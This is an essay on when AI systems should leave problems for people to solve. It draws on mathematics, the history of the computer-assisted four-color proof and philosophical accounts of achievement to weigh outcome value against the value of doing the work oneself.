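# When AI Should Leave a Problem for Humans to Solve

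## The question and three situations in which it arises

AI systems can now solve textbook exercises, recreational puzzles and a growing number of unsolved research problems. Usually the person asking wants only the answer. But sometimes the person who has the problem, or a community that has worked on it for years, also values the work of solving it, and an answer from a machine can reduce or eliminate that value. In those cases, the companies that build AI systems and anyone who designs or uses an AI assistant face the question of when AI should leave a problem for humans to solve.

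Most of the examples come from mathematics, because its problems have exact statements and AI has advanced so quickly there that mathematicians have had to debate the question seriously.

### Three requests that look alike

Suppose three people send an assistant almost the same message, each asking for help proving a mathematical statement. A proof is an argument that derives a statement step by step from things already accepted, so anyone who accepts those things must also accept the statement.

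In one of the three situations, a student has an exercise to hand in. The lecturer already has the proof and set the exercise so that the student would get better at finding proofs. If the assistant writes the proof, the student loses that practice. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, perhaps the most prestigious prize in mathematics, who explain that they often give students problems mainly to develop their skills. Gireeja Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, describes a student who used to be motivated but no longer feels like making an effort now that models can do everything from a prompt. Ranade's own generation could not look answers up quickly, had to struggle with problems alongside friends, and came to love the struggle. A conversation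 with one student is weak evidence about students in general, but it points to a loss that an assistant could not prevent by refusing to answer, because this student lost motivation from knowing that models can do the work, whether or not anyone asks them to.

The next message comes from an amateur who has spent a week on a puzzle. The solution may have been in print for a century, and the amateur has no examination to pass, but an unwanted answer would take away the chance to find it independently. The mathematical physicist John Baez (2026) writes that he rediscovers known things more often than he finds new ones and is happy with both, because either way the world makes more sense to him. He also quotes the mathematician Matilde Marcolli, who sees mathematics as partly a form of self-expression, like the arts, which makes machines that solve problems "essentially irrelevant". Her view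 is a fair reply to the worry that the mere existence of such machines spoils the amateur's hobby, but it helps less once the amateur has typed the puzzle into one. The amateur may want only a hint, or may have had enough and want the answer, and any loss again falls on the person asking.

The last message comes from a researcher and contains an open problem, a precisely stated research question that nobody has yet answered. Many open problems are conjectures, statements that mathematicians have reason to believe but have not proved. If the assistant succeeds, the researcher gains a theorem, but other people lose, such as a doctoral student two years into a thesis on the same conjecture, or a group with a half-developed method that would have been useful for other things. Tao (2026) warned that the mere rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to finish it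 before the original project has reached its potential. Mathematicians who expect this have a reason to stop telling one another what they are working on.

Who bears the loss matters because of consent. The student and the amateur can give up something of their own, and an assistant that refuses them for their own good could be accused of paternalism, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's benefit. The researcher cannot consent on behalf of the doctoral student. But it is far from obvious that the doctoral student has any right to find the problem still unsolved. Mathematicians have always beaten one another to results, and a person can do this kind of damage without AI. *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, in the newsletter Understanding AI, retells the story of William Thurston, who early in his career proved a string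 of dramatic theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, but explained the ideas behind them much less well. Other mathematicians left the area, and it died. Thurston concluded that people had wanted understanding more than answers, but it does not follow that he should have left the theorems unproved.

### Outcome value and process value

Outcome value is the value of having the answer, regardless of how anyone reached it. Process value is the value of working the answer out, either for its own sake or because doing so develops the person.

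A problem from 1983 has both outcome value and process value. The mathematician Yurii Nesterov had devised a faster way for a computer to find the lowest point of a mathematical function. The method gathers speed as it moves downhill, and Nesterov could not prove that it always settles at the bottom instead of overshooting forever. The answer has outcome value because someone who relies on the method would like to know it, and need not care who found it or how. Ernest Ryu, who settled the question in 2025 with help from ChatGPT, told Quanta Magazine in *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that he knew ten people who would very much appreciate a solution. Ryu had tried the problem several times before, and whatever those attempts taught him is process value.

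A problem can be hard without having either kind of value. Tao (2026) gives the example of finding the digit of pi at position 10^(10^10). This is an open problem, but almost nobody should care about it, because the digit is unlikely to reveal anything about any other question. Christoph Brune and Tim van Erven (2026) make a related point in *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for Dutch mathematics. Many hard problems are dull, they write, but the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000, excite people because a respected community cares about them and knows what they mean. If a problem has little process value for anybody, there is no reason to keep AI away from it. When the answer is urgent, for example because it would show that a widely used encryption scheme is unsafe, process value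 is a poor reason for delay.

Process value itself has three parts, which the three requests happen to bring out.

The student's exercise is meant almost entirely to teach. Learning from the work also matters in research. Understanding AI notes that AI can increasingly solve the tractable problems that supervisors have traditionally given graduate students so they learn how to do research.

The amateur stands to lose mainly an achievement, which the philosopher Gwen Bradford defines as a difficult process that competently brings about a product. In *After Math*, Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) draw on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's observation that winning is not the only purpose of playing a game; a well-played game of Go can be an achievement even in defeat. They deny that mathematics as a whole is a game of this sort and consider "keep playing" an unnecessary retreat for the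 profession, but the advice seems about right for a hobbyist with a puzzle.

The work also produces ideas for others, which the researcher's rivals and successors may miss out on. According to the Fields medallists' declaration, the solution of a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insights, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until the result could go into a textbook. Tao (2026) writes that lessons, insights, collaborations and new problems to aim at disappear when AI goes straight for the target. Grant Sanderson (2026) argues in *If math is more than proof* that mathematicians rewarded proofs as a proxy for understanding, and that a proof produced without understanding no longer serves that purpose.

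The signatories of the declaration know better than anyone what work on a famous problem yields, but they also built their careers on such work, which is a reason to look for other evidence before accepting their estimate of the loss. Part of that loss may be recoverable, since people may still learn the ideas from an AI system's proof if they can follow it. Understanding AI quotes a thought experiment by Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, about a library that holds a proof of every theorem and has excellent guides to explain them. Litt expects that mathematicians would be thrilled and would start asking questions at once. A good explanation can also teach a student something, though perhaps less than struggling with the problem would have. It can't give anyone the achievement of having solved the problem.

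### Four things that leaving a problem can mean

An AI developer may decide not to run any system on a problem. This makes no sense for a textbook exercise, because the answer already exists. It is the most protective policy for an open problem, but it also has the largest downside, since everyone who would have benefited from the answer has to wait for a human to find it. It works only if other developers hold back as well.

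A developer may instead attempt the problem and not publish what it finds. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI came close to this in September 2026, when it offered to delay its solution of a famous problem about fluid motion until a mathematician working on related questions had published. An unpublished solution can still be released if the need arises. But it is hard to work enthusiastically on a problem if you suspect that a company has already solved it. Secrecy about failures also does harm. Tao complains that AI companies do not disclose their negative results, and without them a supervisor has little way of telling which problems will still be open when a student finishes.

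In a conversation, the best way for an assistant to leave a problem to a person is to help with part of it. The assistant checks a step, finds a reference or gives a hint, and the person does the rest. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, told Understanding AI that he first forms a picture of a project and its methods, and only then has an AI tool search the literature, fill gaps in proofs and review drafts. He wants it to speed up his own ideas, not replace them. In October 2025, Ryu got only partial help because ChatGPT kept giving him wrong proofs that contained useful steps. He checked each proof, kept the correct parts and fed them back in. After about twelve hours of this over three days, he had a simplified version of the result, and the full proof took a few more days. Ryu did a good share of the work because the model couldn't, but when a model can finish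 the proof in one reply, a person keeps that share only if somebody decides that they should.

Under the mildest policy, the assistant gives a full solution only to people who ask for one. If an amateur describes a week of attempts and asks whether one of them looks promising, the assistant discusses only that attempt. This protects people who know what they want and say so, but not the doctoral student whose conjecture a stranger asks the assistant to resolve.

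### What AI could do in mathematics by late 2026

In July 2025 several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for some of the world's best school students. The problems were hard, but their answers were already known. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, arguably the best-known problem in its branch of geometry. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and widely considered the most famous open problem in mathematics.

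Tao (2026) points out in *Math 2.0*, an October talk, that most problems at the frontier are still unsolved even after huge spending on computing. This is hard to plan around because the boundary between the problems AI can solve and the others is unclear and keeps moving.

Nobody could have checked the Riemann proof by reading it, because it consists of 17 million lines of computer code. Alpöge wrote it in Lean, a programming language that expresses mathematical arguments so precisely that a program called a proof checker can confirm every step. The checker guarantees that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but not that this statement is the one people care about. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematicians' blog Xena, illustrates this with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for whole numbers a, b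 and c above zero and any n above two. Lean accepts the two lines as a well-formed statement. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false when a, b and c are all zero. No proof of it could pass the checker, and a reader in a hurry might not notice why.

For the Riemann hypothesis, volunteers closed this gap within a day. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified on 21 November that the code proves the standard statement and that several independent checkers accept the proof. Experts in number theory had already vetted the statement. The outcome value is therefore secure, and anyone may now rely on the hypothesis. But the ideas in the proof are still hard to understand. Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, and Alberto Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will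 Change Everything*, reports that it ran past 250,000 pages before Alpöge dismissed it as an "unreadable travesty of slop".

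## What mathematicians missed in computer-assisted proofs

Mathematicians argued about an unreadable proof fifty years before the Riemann hypothesis was settled. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken at the University of Illinois proved the four-color theorem with a computer-assisted proof, in which a computer carries out steps that no person checks by hand. People devised the argument and the computer did routine checking, so the case helps separate what mathematicians miss when they cannot read a proof from what they miss when they did not find it themselves.

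The four-color theorem states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two countries sharing a stretch of border have the same color. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces the question to 1852, when Francis Guthrie was coloring the counties of England and noticed that four colors were enough.

### How the proof works

The barrister Alfred Kempe published the basic method in 1879. Suppose that some maps need a fifth color, and take one with the fewest countries. Every map with fewer countries then needs at most four colors, and the aim is to show that this smallest counterexample cannot exist. We can safely assume that no more than three countries meet at any point, and Kempe proved that every such map has a country with five or fewer neighbors. The smallest counterexample must therefore have one too.

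If a country in the smallest counterexample has three neighbors, we can shrink it to a point, color the smaller map with four colors, and put the country back. Its neighbors use at most three colors, so a fourth is free, and the map doesn't need a fifth color. The smallest counterexample therefore has no country with three neighbors.

Four neighbors take a little more work, because they may use all four colors. Suppose the northern neighbor is red, the eastern blue, the southern green and the western yellow. Consider the chain of all countries reachable from the northern neighbor through red and green countries only. If this chain doesn't include the southern neighbor, swapping red and green throughout it causes no clash, because the countries bordering it are blue or yellow. The swap turns the northern neighbor green and frees red for the middle country. If the chain does include the southern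 neighbor, it forms a closed belt with the middle country, separating the eastern neighbor from the western one. No chain of blue and yellow countries can cross this belt, so swapping blue and yellow along the eastern neighbor's chain turns that neighbor yellow, leaves the western one unchanged, and frees blue for the middle country.

A configuration is a country or a cluster of countries. Mathematicians call it reducible if an argument like this shows that the smallest counterexample cannot contain it. Kempe thought he had also shown that a country with five neighbors is reducible. His argument made two swaps at once, and in 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out that one swap can interfere with the other.

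Mathematicians repaired the argument by replacing the five-neighbor country with larger clusters of countries. The repaired argument needs a list of reducible clusters such that every map contains at least one of them. To show that every map contains a cluster on the list, mathematicians use discharging, a bookkeeping method that Heinrich Heesch invented. They give each country a charge of six minus its number of neighbors. If every country has at least five neighbors, only those with exactly five have a positive charge, and a formula by Leonhard Euler implies that the charges add up to 12.

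Now let every five-neighbor country give a fifth of a unit to each neighbor that itself has seven or more neighbors. Suppose that no five-neighbor country touches a five- or six-neighbor country. Then each five-neighbor country gives away its whole unit and ends at zero. A seven-neighbor country starts at −1 and would need six donors to end above zero, but two of any six donors in a ring of seven must touch, which we assumed doesn't happen. An eight-neighbor country starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, and countries with more neighbors end even further below zero. So no country ends with a positive charge, which contradicts the total still being 12. Every such map must therefore contain a five-neighbor country that touches a five- or six-neighbor country.

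Neither of those pairs is reducible by the known methods, so mathematicians moved on to bigger clusters and more elaborate rules for moving charge. The work of reducing a cluster grows quickly with the size of the ring of countries around it, because one has to consider every coloring of the ring. In 1913 George Birkhoff reduced a cluster by hand whose ring of six countries had 31 essentially different colorings, while a ring of 14 has 199,291.

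Appel and Haken kept adjusting their rules until every map had to contain a cluster that their programs could reduce. They analyzed about 10,000 neighborhoods by hand and used 1,200 hours of computer time. Later accounts give different numbers of clusters because the two men kept removing superfluous ones. The July 1976 preprint had 1,936, the proof in the *Illinois Journal of Mathematics* has 1,482, and they eventually got down to 1,405. Their 1977 *Scientific American* article, *The solution of the four-color-map problem*, also gives 1,482.

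### The reception

Haken presented the proof that August at a meeting in Toronto, in a hall packed with mathematicians. Donald Albers, who reported on the event, expected a great ovation but heard "polite applause". Ted Swart, who had been working towards his own proof, remembered slightly warmer applause. According to Albers, one mathematician after another was uneasy that a computer had played a major role. Many suggested, and some perhaps hoped, that the printouts contained an error, and they also hoped for a much shorter proof.

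Mathematicians had three complaints about the proof of the four color theorem: it might be wrong, no person could check all of it by hand, and it did not explain why four colors are enough. Some of these complaints have held up much better than others.

The possibility of error was the easiest problem to address. Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors. She corrected all but fifty herself, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken found this reassuring, because a faulty cluster could always be replaced by others without invalidating the whole proof. The journal's referees used the full notes to check the discharging and an independent program to check the reductions. In the early 1980s mathematicians began to hear rumors of a serious error, which probably grew out of a mistake that Haken took two weeks to fix.

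These checks did not satisfy everyone. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, wrote that the 1976 proof "has not been fully accepted". They would tolerate the computer as a possible "necessary evil", but they were more disturbed by the part that people were supposed to check by hand. It was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of it. They tried to read the proof in 1993, soon gave up, and spent a year making their own by the same general method. Their proof has 633 clusters and 32 rules for moving charge, compared with the 487 rules Wilson counts in the original, and it uses a computer for both halves. A student of one of the referees repeated both computations with his own programs on two different processors and found no discrepancies.

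In 2004 the computer scientist Georges Gonthier formalized this newer proof, rewriting it in a language a proof checker can process. The checker, Coq, does the same job as Lean, and it accepted some sixty thousand lines. Readers still have to trust the checker, which other mathematicians use for many other proofs, and the definitions of "map" and "four-colorable", which anyone with the training can read. Together, Robertson and colleagues and Gonthier answered the complaint about errors roughly as well as anyone could ask.

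### Can anyone survey the proof?

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko sharpened the complaint about checking in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance*. A proof is surveyable if a person can go through it from beginning to end and see that it is right. Tymoczko argued that surveyability is part of what mathematicians had always meant by a proof. Nobody can survey the reductions in the four-color proof, and mathematicians believe them because they trust that the computer worked properly. The evidence for that is the same kind that supports a belief about a telescope. Tymoczko concluded that anyone who accepts the theorem has let experiment into mathematics and changed the meaning of "proof".

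Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying is how people recognize a proof and is not part of the definition of one, so a new instrument that lets them recognize longer proofs does not change the concept. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that ordinary proofs had always depended partly on experience, because anyone who relies on a long calculation trusts that the person or device doing it made no mistake. Swart pointed out that computers, unlike people, do not get tired or lose concentration.

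Cases from outside computing favor the replies to Tymoczko. Mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups around 1980. Its proof ran to roughly 10,000 pages by hundreds of contributors, and at the time nobody had written it down in one place. If a proof must be something one person can survey, many mathematicians had already given up that requirement for a proof written by people. Still, Tymoczko was right that something had changed, because the steps of the four-color proof can't convince a reader the way Kempe's argument about four neighbors can.

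The later proofs were safer to accept, but still nobody could survey them. The half of the 1997 proof that shows every map contains one of the 633 clusters relies on about 13,000 lines of case analysis. Robertson and colleagues noted that a person could check any line, but that the whole was too long to "really" check by hand. Gonthier's version is even longer.

By 2026 graph theorists were quite relaxed about computer-assisted proofs. In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) gave a new proof with more than 8,200 clusters, and they remark that no human needs to look at them. The programs cover more than 2^100 possible neighborhoods by sorting them into groups. The team did not formalize the proof, partly because the computation is large enough to need C++, a fast programming language that no proof checker yet handles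 in full. They also had Google's Gemini check the code, but note that this guarantees nothing. They still want people to read, understand and verify everything except the running of the programs. Doing without a computer also still counts as a merit. Five months earlier, in *5-Coloring Planar Graphs with a Color Class of Order at Most |V|/6*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and Miyashita (2025) pointed out that their proof of a related result was "fully verifiable without computer assistance", unlike the four-color theorem.

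### Why are four colors enough?

The longest-lasting complaint is that the proof doesn't explain why the theorem is true. The mathematician Ian Stewart, whom Wilson quotes, found that the answer "appears as a kind of monstrous coincidence". The proof produces a list of reducible clusters that no map can avoid, and the reader can confirm that the list works, but finds no reason to have expected it. Appel agreed that a clean and elegant proof would be nicer. Paul Halmos, in *Has progress in mathematics slowed down?* (1990), compared the computer to an oracle and could not easily say what anyone had learned from it. He expected that in a hundred years the theorem would be an exercise for graduate students, provable in a couple of pages with concepts not yet invented.

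In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston, whose early theorems about foliations had driven other people out of the subject, argued that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem or the proof. He thought people wanted to understand, and knowing that the theorem was true did not give them that. The essay compares this with what happens when people first get access to a computer. They may print a table of the first ten thousand primes, then realize that they have no use for it and wanted to understand something about primes. Thurston asks how mathematicians advance human understanding, and he considers proof one of several ways to do so.

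One objection is that the four-color theorem might have no proof of the traditional kind. Appel and Haken raised this possibility, pointing out that logicians had known since the 1930s of short statements whose shortest proofs are too long for anyone to write down. There is some evidence for this, at least for proofs by their method. Edward Moore constructed a map in which even the smallest reducible cluster has a ring of 12, so any successful list must include a cluster with a ring at least that large, and a ring of 12 has 22,144 colorings. Wilson concludes that a proof along these lines is almost certainly out of reach without a computer. But this doesn't rule out a proof based on some other idea, and it doesn't help someone who wants to know why the theorem is true.

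The simpler proof did not explain why the list exists. In *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* (1998), Thomas still called the result "not yet fully understood", although he and three others had just proved it again. Gonthier's formalization follows the same argument, so it has the same gap. Gonthier wrote in 2008, however, that formalizing the proof had forced him to understand how it works, and he had to replace some loose appeals to pictures of the plane with exact combinatorial statements. This improved understanding of the proof but did not make the list's existence any less surprising.

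Mathematicians have kept looking for a reason why the four color theorem is true. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024) gives what its authors describe as the first new proof in 111 years that Birkhoff's cluster is reducible. They could prove the whole theorem again by applying the same method to the other 632 clusters on the 1997 list, but they remark that this would require no new theory. They are more interested in whether the method could reduce the single country with five neighbors, because that would complete Kempe's original proof.

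The 2026 proof offers some explanation, even though it uses more computing than any earlier one. The older proofs showed only that a map must contain at least one reducible cluster or a certain kind of short loop that serves the same purpose. Inoue and colleagues show that the number of separate clusters and loops grows in proportion to the size of the map. Some occur in flat regions, where every country has six neighbors and earlier authors had not looked. A program can therefore remove many at once, which cuts the work of coloring a map of n countries from about n² steps to about n log n. For a million countries, ignoring constant factors, that is twenty million steps instead of a trillion. If suitable clusters turn up almost everywhere, Stewart's coincidence looks a little less monstrous. Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026) reports that the team is now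 using the techniques on maps drawn on other surfaces, such as a doughnut. Carsten Thomassen, a member of the team, is pleased with the result but would still like a proof that doesn't need a computer.

### Two later cases

The Kepler conjecture, which had a similar history, holds that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the one grocers use for oranges, which fills about 74 percent. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, consisting of about 300 pages of text and extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for years and reported that they were 99 percent certain it was correct but could not certify the calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* still published the proof in 2005.

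By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole proof. It finished in 2014 and removed the referees' remaining doubt. To make the argument easier to formalize, Hales also reorganized it around a different way of dividing up the space between the balls, and the revised methods helped settle two other conjectures about packing. But the proof still depends on an enormous calculation, so anyone who felt in 1998 that it lacked an explanation could still object in 2014.

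*Letter to Mathematical Intelligencer* (1986), a draft in the files of the computer scientist John McCarthy, had predicted that more use of computers would make the proof of the four-color theorem more elegant and intelligible as well as more convincing. It called for a single program, itself proved correct by machine. Gonthier's work was certainly more convincing, but the best evidence that formalization can also improve understanding comes from a theorem that people had proved entirely by hand.

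Peter Scholze, a 2018 Fields medalist, had proved a theorem with Dustin Clausen about liquid vector spaces, which are part of a theory meant to make algebraic methods work better for objects built from the real numbers. The proof was so intricate that Scholze was not completely sure of it and doubted that many others had gone through the details. In December 2020 he asked on the Xena blog for volunteers to formalize it in Lean. Johan Commelin led the project, called the Liquid Tensor Experiment. His group finished the most difficult part in about six months and the whole theorem in July 2022.

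The proof was correct apart from small imprecisions, and in June 2021 Scholze reported that he had also learned what made it work. When he posted the challenge, he had not understood why the proof had to switch from the real numbers to a stranger number system. The volunteers had to formalize a good deal of convex geometry for one lemma, which made Scholze realize that the key step turned a non-convex problem about real numbers into a convex one about integers. Commelin also found that a simpler construction could replace a heavy piece of machinery in the original proof.

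This single case rests largely on Scholze's own account, but it is enough to refute the claim that computer help must reduce understanding. It is weaker evidence that a finished machine proof would have the same effect. In 2021 people wrote the Lean code, and they asked Scholze whenever they could not see how to fill in a step. The checker accepted nothing vague, so someone had to understand each step well enough to spell it out. If an AI system writes the code, nobody has to understand the steps that well. The volunteers who certified the Riemann proof did not first have to understand its ideas.

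### Explanation and the struggle to find a proof

None of the three complaints was that a computer had deprived Appel and Haken of the work, on which they had spent about four years. In 1975 the program began to surprise them with strategies that were often cleverer than theirs, which they recalled with pleasure. But later that year they discarded it and did the discharging by hand because this gave them more freedom. The proof was their achievement in Bradford's sense.

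Other people did lose the chance to finish first, though they would have lost just as much to a proof done by hand. Heesch had pursued the problem for more than forty years, and Appel and Haken's method was essentially his. Wilson describes Heesch as very distressed, though he later sent Haken his list of 2,669 reducible clusters. Frank Allaire had better reduction methods than Appel and Haken and expected to finish within months. He was bitterly disappointed, and then refereed half of their paper.

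One objection from the time does resemble the worries of 2026. The head of a mathematics department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students. He explained that no first-rate mathematician would now work on the problem, because none could be the first to solve it, and so "a decent proof might be delayed indefinitely". The Fields medallists' declaration expresses a similar fear about AI and famous problems. The department head was wrong about first-rate mathematicians. Robertson and colleagues took up the problem less than twenty years later, partly because the first proof was so unsatisfying. He may have been right about the delay, since there is still no proof of the kind he wanted. But mathematicians had also failed to find one in the 124 years before the computer proof, so it is hard to blame Appel and Haken for the delay.

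Thurston once did what the department head would have wished. After what happened with foliations, when he turned to three-dimensional spaces he concentrated on explaining definitions and ways of thinking, and was slow to publish proofs of all the theorems he could prove. This left room for others to find proofs and get credit, and he thought the field had flourished because of it. He treated explanation and the chance to find a proof as separate things, and tried to give people both.

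Wanting an explanation can also conflict with wanting to search for one. The 1976 computer proof explained little, so it left mathematicians something to look for. If an AI system produced a one-page proof of the four-color theorem, with an idea that made the result obvious, it would answer the objections of Stewart, Halmos and the department head. It would also end a search that Thomassen told Quanta Magazine he "will never stop thinking about."

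## Judging whether AI help takes away an achievement

The proof of the four-color theorem was Appel and Haken's achievement, even though they left part of the work to a computer. Someone who pastes a conjecture into an assistant and gets back a proof has a much weaker claim to an achievement. Most cases fall in between, and to judge them we need to know what makes something an achievement and why achievements are worth having.

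### What counts as an achievement

Gwen Bradford defines achievement in her book *Achievement* (2015) and summarizes her reasoning in *Featured Philosop-her* (2016). She argues that every achievement has a process that ends in a product, as a climb ends with someone standing on top of Everest. The product need not be valuable in itself, since there is nothing especially good about being on top of a mountain. But having a process and a product is not enough, because an acorn growing into an oak tree has both and nobody would call that an achievement. The process must also be difficult and carried out competently.

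How difficult a task is depends on who does it and how they do it. Tying shoelaces is an achievement for someone with one arm, though not for most people, and reaching the summit of Everest as a helicopter passenger is hardly an achievement. According to *Review of Gwen Bradford* (von Kriegstein, 2016), Bradford's book treats difficulty purely as a matter of effort. Complexity makes a task difficult only if it demands effort, so a conversation in your native language is quite easy despite being very complex. A simple task can also be hard, such as holding a heavy rock over your head for two minutes. Only effort above a certain intensity counts, because otherwise a long enough stretch of light work would be more difficult than an hour of extreme exertion.

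The competence condition rules out lucky results such as winning the lottery. Bradford considers requiring that the process reliably lead to the product, but rejects this because some real achievements could easily have failed. For example, the development of penicillin involved a good deal of luck, and the winner of a close race might have lost. As von Kriegstein explains Bradford's proposal, someone instead brings about a product competently if they have enough justified true beliefs about how their actions cause it. A belief counts for more if it covers more of the causal chain. Building a robot competently takes more knowledge than tying a shoe.

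For a result to be someone's achievement, their competence also has to produce it. Suppose a mathematician works skillfully on a conjecture for a month and gets nowhere. A colleague glances at the notes, thinks of an unrelated idea, and proves the conjecture that evening. The month's work was difficult and competent, and it led to a proof, but the proof is the colleague's achievement.

### Why difficulty might be good

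People usually try to avoid difficulty, so it is a little strange that it should make anything valuable. Bradford explains its value with perfectionism, the theory that it is good for people to exercise characteristically human capacities. Perfectionists since Aristotle have counted rationality among these capacities, and she adds the will. Difficult work exercises the will, competent work exercises rationality, and an achievement exercises both in a single activity. Von Kriegstein reports that she thinks this combination gives an achievement some additional value. The book assumes perfectionism without arguing for it, so this explanation won't persuade anyone who thinks that only pleasure is good.

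Robert Nozick's experience machine is a thought experiment that gives a reason to doubt that only pleasure is good. The machine stimulates the brain to give its user the pleasure of any activity. Users may believe they are curing cancer or climbing Everest, but they are doing neither, and if their lives lack something, this is a large part of it. People want to do things as well as experience doing them. An assistant that hands over a proof deceives nobody, and the proof is real, but a user who wanted to prove the theorem still hasn't done so.

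Games are a useful test because their goals are usually worthless. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles." The player aims at something you can describe without mentioning the game, such as a ball being in a hole. The rules forbid the most efficient ways to achieve this, so a golfer may not carry the ball down the fairway and drop it in. The player accepts the rules because they make the game possible, so a farmer who harvests by hand only because a machine costs too much is not playing a game.

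By this definition, AI turns some mathematics into a game. In 1990, people had to struggle with a hard puzzle because they had no assistant to ask. Someone who works on the same puzzle without an assistant in 2026 gives up a more efficient means for the sake of the activity, as the climber does by not taking the helicopter. But it is a game only if the solver chooses to work without the assistant. If a person wants the answer and an assistant refuses to give it, the person is in the same position as the farmer.

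In *Games and the Good*, Hurka and Tasioulas debate why playing games is worthwhile. Hurka argues that reaching a trivial goal by a hard route is valuable because difficult activities are good in themselves. He sees a second good in choosing a game because it is hard, since the player then loves a good thing for the property that makes it good. A professional golfer who cares only about the money misses this second good.

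Hurka also has a model of what makes one achievement greater than another. It gives each goal one unit of value, plus one more for every goal achieved as a means to it. If reaching a goal requires reaching two smaller goals, and each of those requires two more, there are seven goals in all. The four at the bottom get one unit each, the two in the middle get three each, and the one at the top gets seven, for a total of 17. Seven unconnected goals would be worth only seven. Hurka calls the numbers artificial, but the model fits the way a long proof depends on smaller results. It can also give little value to goals that merely repeat one another, which may be why Appel and Haken lost so little by leaving the reductions to a computer.

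In the other half of the paper, John Tasioulas replies that the main good in games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* partly agrees and partly disagrees with both views. How much our amateur loses by being given an unwanted answer to the puzzle depends on which good matters more. If it is play, the week of enjoyable failed attempts was already worth having, and the answer only ends the fun. But if achievement matters more, the amateur still lacks the most important part, and the answer permanently removes the chance to get it.

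### Objections to valuing effort

Bradford accepts that washing all your clothes by hand with a washboard would be an achievement because it is difficult, and points out that people bake bread and brew beer at home when they could easily buy better. If difficulty is good, it might seem that people should make their lives harder for no reason, but there are usually more valuable things to do than wash clothes by hand, and many of them are also achievements.

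That reply works for hobbies, but it is incomplete. A mathematician who writes out a proof with the wrong hand also makes the work harder, yet it is hard to believe that this adds anything. Hurka's model explains this case better, because writing with the wrong hand adds no new goals that contribute to the proof. Similarly, an assistant that formats the references or does a routine calculation saves effort but takes away almost nothing of value.

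Gifted people are a bigger problem for the account. If difficulty is only a matter of effort, Michael Phelps achieved no more by winning Olympic gold than a third-grader does by swimming a mile within an hour. Bradford replies, according to von Kriegstein, that the gold medal would have been a remarkable achievement for most human swimmers. This seems to miss the point, because we admire what Phelps did, not the effort it would have taken somebody else. People who are completely absorbed in a task also raise a question, since they may work extremely hard without having to force themselves. A later paper, *On Being Difficult* (von Kriegstein, 2019), argues that difficulty involves more than intense effort.

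*Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) proposes a better answer, which keeps perfectionism but drops the focus on the will. On this view, an achievement is an activity that fully exercises any of a range of human capacities. A mathematician who sees a proof in five minutes has exercised a great deal of understanding, even if it took little willpower, while someone who gets the same proof from an AI assistant in five minutes has not. Talent and AI both reduce the effort, but the talented mathematician still uses their own abilities to find the proof.

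It also seems to matter what the effort is for. Bradford (2012) argues in *The Value of Achievements* that the worth of the product is not enough to explain an achievement's value, but she agrees that a good product adds to it. Hurka also holds that a good product adds value, and he compares two equally complex activities, one that frees a nation from oppression and one that wins a chess tournament. He considers the first the greater achievement and says we should admire Nelson Mandela more than Garry Kasparov.

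The added value depends on whether the work was needed. Hurka borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of someone who spends a lifetime trying to preserve Venice. If the city survives largely because of those efforts, the person's life has gone better. But if people could get food by pushing a button, those who farmed anyway would miss the value of actually feeding anyone.

AI can therefore diminish the achievements of people who never use it. Suppose a mathematician spends two years proving a theorem that others need, and an assistant could have proved it in an afternoon. The process was as difficult and as competent as it would have been without AI. But the theorem's users did not depend on the mathematician the way Venice depended on its defender. Someone solving a puzzle for fun loses much less, because nobody else needed the answer.

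### Achievement gaps

In 2021 the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm applied Bradford's work to paid employment. They argued that automation creates "achievement gaps", where people could once achieve something through their work and no longer can. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, sets out and criticizes their argument. Danaher and Nyholm assess an achievement at work by the value of what the worker produces, how much the worker contributed to it, what the worker gave up in committing to it, and whether the worker acted voluntarily. They think automation tends to reduce all of these except voluntariness.

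A machine can have this effect without taking over the whole job. It may leave a person to supervise it, maintain it or follow its instructions. As an example of following instructions, Danaher and Nyholm describe an Amazon warehouse worker who walks a route that an algorithm has planned. Scripter doubts that choosing a route through a warehouse was ever much of an achievement and thinks the worker loses autonomy instead. This seems right, and it applies to AI assistants too. A person who does whatever an assistant suggests may lose control of a project even if there was little in it to achieve.

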